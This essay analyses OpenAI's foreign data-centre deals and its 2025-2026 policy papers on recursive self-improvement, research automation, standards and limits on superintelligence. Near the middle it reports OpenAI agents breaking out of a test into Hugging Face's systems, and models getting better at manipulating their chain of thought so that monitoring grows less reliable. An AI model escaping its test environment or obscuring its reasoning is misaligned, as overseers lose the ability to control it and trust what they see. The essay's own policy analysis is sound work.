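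### Objections and OpenAI's replies

The UAE is an awkward first partner for a program meant to spread democratic AI. It is a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties, and OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE included no limits on how the government could use OpenAI's models.

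OpenAI generally replies that it offers countries an alternative to authoritarian AI, and that working closely with the US government is the best way to advance democratic AI. This has some merit as foreign policy, since the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. But American chips don't make people in the UAE any safer from surveillance, so "democratic" seems to describe the country that supplies the AI more than the one that buys it.

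OpenAI called both projects "sovereign", but a local data center gives a country only partial control. It can keep medical records or bank data in the country and under its courts, which is enough for some customers. OpenAI made roughly this limited claim when it said Stargate UK would suit uses "where jurisdiction matters". OpenAI still decides who has access to the model and when to update or withdraw it, and the US government decides which chips may be exported. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can also order US companies to hand over data they control abroad.

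OpenAI's security rules make the dependence worse, because tighter control of its models leaves the host with less say over them. The UK learned in April 2026 that an American company could halt a "sovereign" British project with an emailed statement. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reported similar concerns about Nvidia's investment in British AI safety research. A partner could reduce the risk by buying from several suppliers or keeping the ability to run other models on the same chips.

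To keep the chips secure, OpenAI promises hardware-backed protections, strict control over staff, and cooperation with the American officials who enforce export controls. The measures are sensible, but the security paper gives no details that an outsider could check, such as who would count the chips or inspect the site. Smuggling may not be the main danger anyway, because racks of chips on one guarded campus are fairly easy to count, whereas someone in China could rent time on them over the internet without moving anything. The paper also mentions physical security, but the war has shown that a data center well protected against thieves can still be an easy target for missiles.

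### What the agreements reveal about self-improvement

Neither the original offer nor the security paper mentions AI doing AI research, and nearly all of what OpenAI offers would be worth selling even if AI never improved itself. Only the principle of keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America might reflect a belief in recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Finished models can run in many places, and customers sometimes need them to run in their own country. Recursive self-improvement would happen wherever the company does its research. OpenAI promoted the British site for local uses and the Emirati one for the number of people within 2,000 miles, so both were mainly places to run models. The company was building that capacity abroad while promising to keep the leading edge in the United States.

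A company that expected RSI would have good reason to do this, because the country with the best research clusters might pull far ahead. An ordinary software company would also have good reason if it wanted its researchers close together and its servers near its customers. A company that needed the Trump administration to approve chip exports would make the same promise whatever it believed about RSI. Since all three would sign much the same agreements, someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that OpenAI was planning around RSI should still be near 30 percent after reading them.

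The Abu Dhabi cluster might lower that number slightly. The same chips can train models or run them, and a gigawatt is enough for serious research. Aschenbrenner, who did expect an intelligence explosion, wanted such clusters in the United States or close allies, because a dictatorship might steal the models or seize the buildings. OpenAI could reply that it decides which models to send. In April 2025, the framework it uses for those decisions already listed AI self-improvement as a risk, alongside biological and cyber risks. OpenAI could therefore use the framework to decide not to send a self-improving model abroad.

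How OpenAI divides its compute between customers and its own research would be better evidence of what it expects. In August 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a lease for ten times the capacity planned for Stargate UAE. If most of that capacity went to automated researchers, we would learn more about OpenAI's expectations than from any of its agreements with foreign governments.

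## Self-improving AI in OpenAI's later proposals

OpenAI first raised recursive self-improvement (RSI) in its advice to governments in *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025. OpenAI wrote that its best systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. It also estimated that the price of a given level of AI ability was falling fortyfold a year; Altman had said tenfold in February.

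OpenAI described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press, so society has time to adapt and ordinary policy will work. OpenAI wanted almost no new rules in that case for models about as capable as that year's, and no "50-state patchwork" of state laws. In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, and OpenAI doubted that "typical regulation" could do much. It said companies would then need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments on matters such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement.

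This comes close to answering the third of the three tests directly, since OpenAI says its advice depends on how fast AI develops. But the advice is convenient for the company either way. Under it, regulation is unnecessary if progress is slow and ineffective if progress is fast, which leaves legislators little to do. OpenAI did write that accountability to public institutions should come first, but it didn't say what form that would take.

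### Planning for superintelligence without self-improvement

Five months later OpenAI's global affairs team released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page paper about superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. When it introduced the paper, the company wrote that "incremental policy updates won't be enough." Most of the proposals, which are listed in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, are about money and work. A public wealth fund would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Taxes would shift toward capital, because wages may no longer support public programs. Cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed a set threshold.

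None of the twenty ideas mentions AI that improves itself. The closest is a set of "model containment playbooks", plans for limiting the harm from dangerous or uncontrolled systems, but a government would also want those for a stolen model. Likewise, a wealth fund makes sense whenever profits go to the owners of capital, whether people or AI did the research. Judged by these ideas, the paper fails the second and third tests, although it plans for a more extreme future than any in the papers of early 2025.

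Critics mostly questioned whether OpenAI was sincere. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a "New Deal"*, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who pointed out that such changes need enormous political effort and won't emerge by themselves. Leicht called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked the ideas on audits and incident reports, but noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee campaigning against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

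Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, argued that the paper is advertising. His best example is the proposal to help workers start companies by letting AI handle their overhead, which gives government no stated role and describes a product OpenAI sells. He also compared the paper with California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill that Lehane had complained about in 2025. OpenAI had opposed the bill, which included outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster. Salvaggio acknowledged that the company may have objected to a state writing the rules, or to the details. The advertising charge fits the proposal for higher taxes on capital less well, because they would cost OpenAI's own investors money, though the company risks little by proposing a tax that Congress is unlikely to pass.

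The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI, 2026) had the opposite worry, that the paper welcomed "vast new government powers" and would entangle business with the state.

### The federal blueprint of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI first made requests that depend on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The paper reports "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, meaning that AI is already speeding up AI development. It calls RSI potentially "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade" and says that policymakers can see very little of it.

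The blueprint would give companies duties that a court could enforce. They would have to:

- test their models for severe risks, including progress toward RSI, and publish how they track that progress
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report serious safety incidents
- protect whistleblowers and secure their unreleased models against theft

OpenAI took most of this from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It proposed that Congress adopt it nationally and then preempt state laws on the same risks, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI was now offering much more for preemption than in March 2025, when Lehane had offered voluntary testing. The change of attitude toward the states is also striking, because one of the three laws is California's SB 53, and Calvin had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine that bill.

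The blueprint gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, two ways to examine frontier models. One is mandatory testing of the most capable models before public release, which would begin once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. An administration could therefore weaken the system by underfunding CAISI.

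CAISI's other source of information would be periodic assessments not tied to any release. Developers above a certain level of capability would share RSI-related measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check the measurements. The assessors would also look at how companies use powerful models internally.

These assessments are the part of the blueprint that fits RSI best. Testing before release protects the public from a company's products, but a model can help build its successor inside the laboratory, perhaps months before release or without ever being released, so a government that checks only products would find out late. The request therefore nearly passes the second test, although assessors could also use their access to look for theft or dangerous experiments. CAISI would report its findings to policymakers, who might decide on "additional safeguards".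 The weakness is that OpenAI doesn't say which measurements should prompt action or what the action should be.

Much of the rest does not depend on RSI. OpenAI again asks for investment in chips, energy and infrastructure, now with tighter export controls, and says that leadership in compute is "a frontier safety strategy" as well as an economic one. One argument for this is that a government needs computing power to test models, and a country far ahead can more easily slow down. But OpenAI already wanted the same construction in 2025 for the sake of jobs and market share, so the new safety argument is weak evidence that safety concerns led to the request.

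Six days after the blueprint, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI doing AI research would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress within the next few years". They also wanted an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, as OpenAI had proposed in 2023. But they softened the company's own goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that in October 2025 OpenAI had aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June, OpenAI instead described AI working "in tandem" with its researchers.

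### What the agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, is the most detailed account the company has given of automation in its own laboratory. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task on a computer by itself, and an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. Before June, agents had worked fewer total workdays than humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so they overstate its own costs if those prices include a profit.

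OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set and defined this goal and measured the result itself. It also reported strong progress toward its 2028 goal.

OpenAI's 3.1 figure measures "effort", but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. If four agents spend the night on a dead end, the total rises by at least four workdays, though the research may not have advanced.

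The speed of research depends on how much of the work people still do, as Aschenbrenner argued. Suppose agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people. The time needed falls from 1 to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the speedup is 1 divided by that. If agents make half of the work four times faster, the time is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and research as a whole is 1.6 times faster. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman imagined doing a decade of research in a year. For that, agents would have to take over at least 90 percent of the work.

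OpenAI's other data suggest that people still do the work that is hard to delegate. High-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measurements, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck and compute may become another.

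The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but agents also let people try things they would otherwise have skipped, and the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. However, OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, and more chips would allow more experiments even without agents. The figures support an acceleration, but its size is unknown.

In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it put further restrictions on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, because of signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week the computing power for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed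 fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed. A rule that restricts one dangerous model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory's AI work overall.

### "An Alien Mind"

On the same day, Pachocki (2026) explained the reasoning behind the figures in *An Alien Mind*. He has "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI. He says OpenAI directs its research toward RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole.

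Pachocki's main worry is that people are becoming less able to see what the models are doing. OpenAI has relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing out any reasoning. He wants governments to turn the safety frameworks that companies now adopt voluntarily into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

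Kahn finds Pachocki's argument circular, because its best reason for quickly training smarter models is to defend against the dangers of other smart models. Pachocki also hopes for slowdowns, which is compatible with this argument if all the leading laboratories slow down together. If they don't, each can use the others' progress as its reason to continue, and Pachocki gives no rule for deciding when defense justifies going faster. That helps explain why OpenAI's next proposals were about coordination.

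### Standards and the Security Council

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the body is modeled on the self-regulatory organization that oversees American brokers. Six days later, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international effort.

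Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas that the standards could cover:

- how to measure progress toward RSI, including how much autonomous research happens inside a company
- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify and report incidents

The second item recalls Altman's 2015 suggestion that self-improving software should require human intervention at each iteration. This item passes the second test about as clearly, because a rule about automated research would be useless if people did all the research. But OpenAI specified that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI also wrote that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today". The network of safety institutes that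 it wanted to build on includes Japan, India and Kenya, among others, but not China, the rival in nearly all of Lehane's arguments.

Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. He also said that if AI is to be democratic, laboratories in San Francisco can't make the most important decisions alone. OpenAI's three principles of democratic AI in 2025 did not include this idea.

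Altman's principle is much stricter than his proposals. If a risk of one in a thousand is unacceptable, somebody needs the authority to reject a company's safety case. He asked for common tests, rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, which would help whoever had that authority but wouldn't give it to anyone.

### Limits on superintelligence

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared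 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

The company suggests using perplexity as the measure, as Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to counting compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

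Pachocki's scores have two drawbacks for setting limits. They describe a model after its initial training on text, so they can miss abilities that it gains from later reinforcement learning. They also compare models with each other, while the proposed limits are relative to people.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They say only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Since Pachocki had already reported that monitoring was getting less reliable, current models may be close to such a threshold. In 2023 Altman and Brockman were more specific, proposing a limit on annual growth in capability and an international inspectorate.

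Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that the head of a leading AI company might be able to do something about the pace. OpenAI answers that a cautious company falls behind unless the others accept the same rules, and that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". This is a reasonable argument for shared limits, but it works only if the limits are specific enough for companies to notice when a competitor breaks them.

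Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on AI development the same day, citing the approach of RSI as a main reason. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This rule passes the second test more clearly than OpenAI's limits do, because it matters only if models help to build their successors, whereas superintelligence could come from scaling alone. The delay is short and binds only one company, but outsiders can tell what Anthropic has promised.
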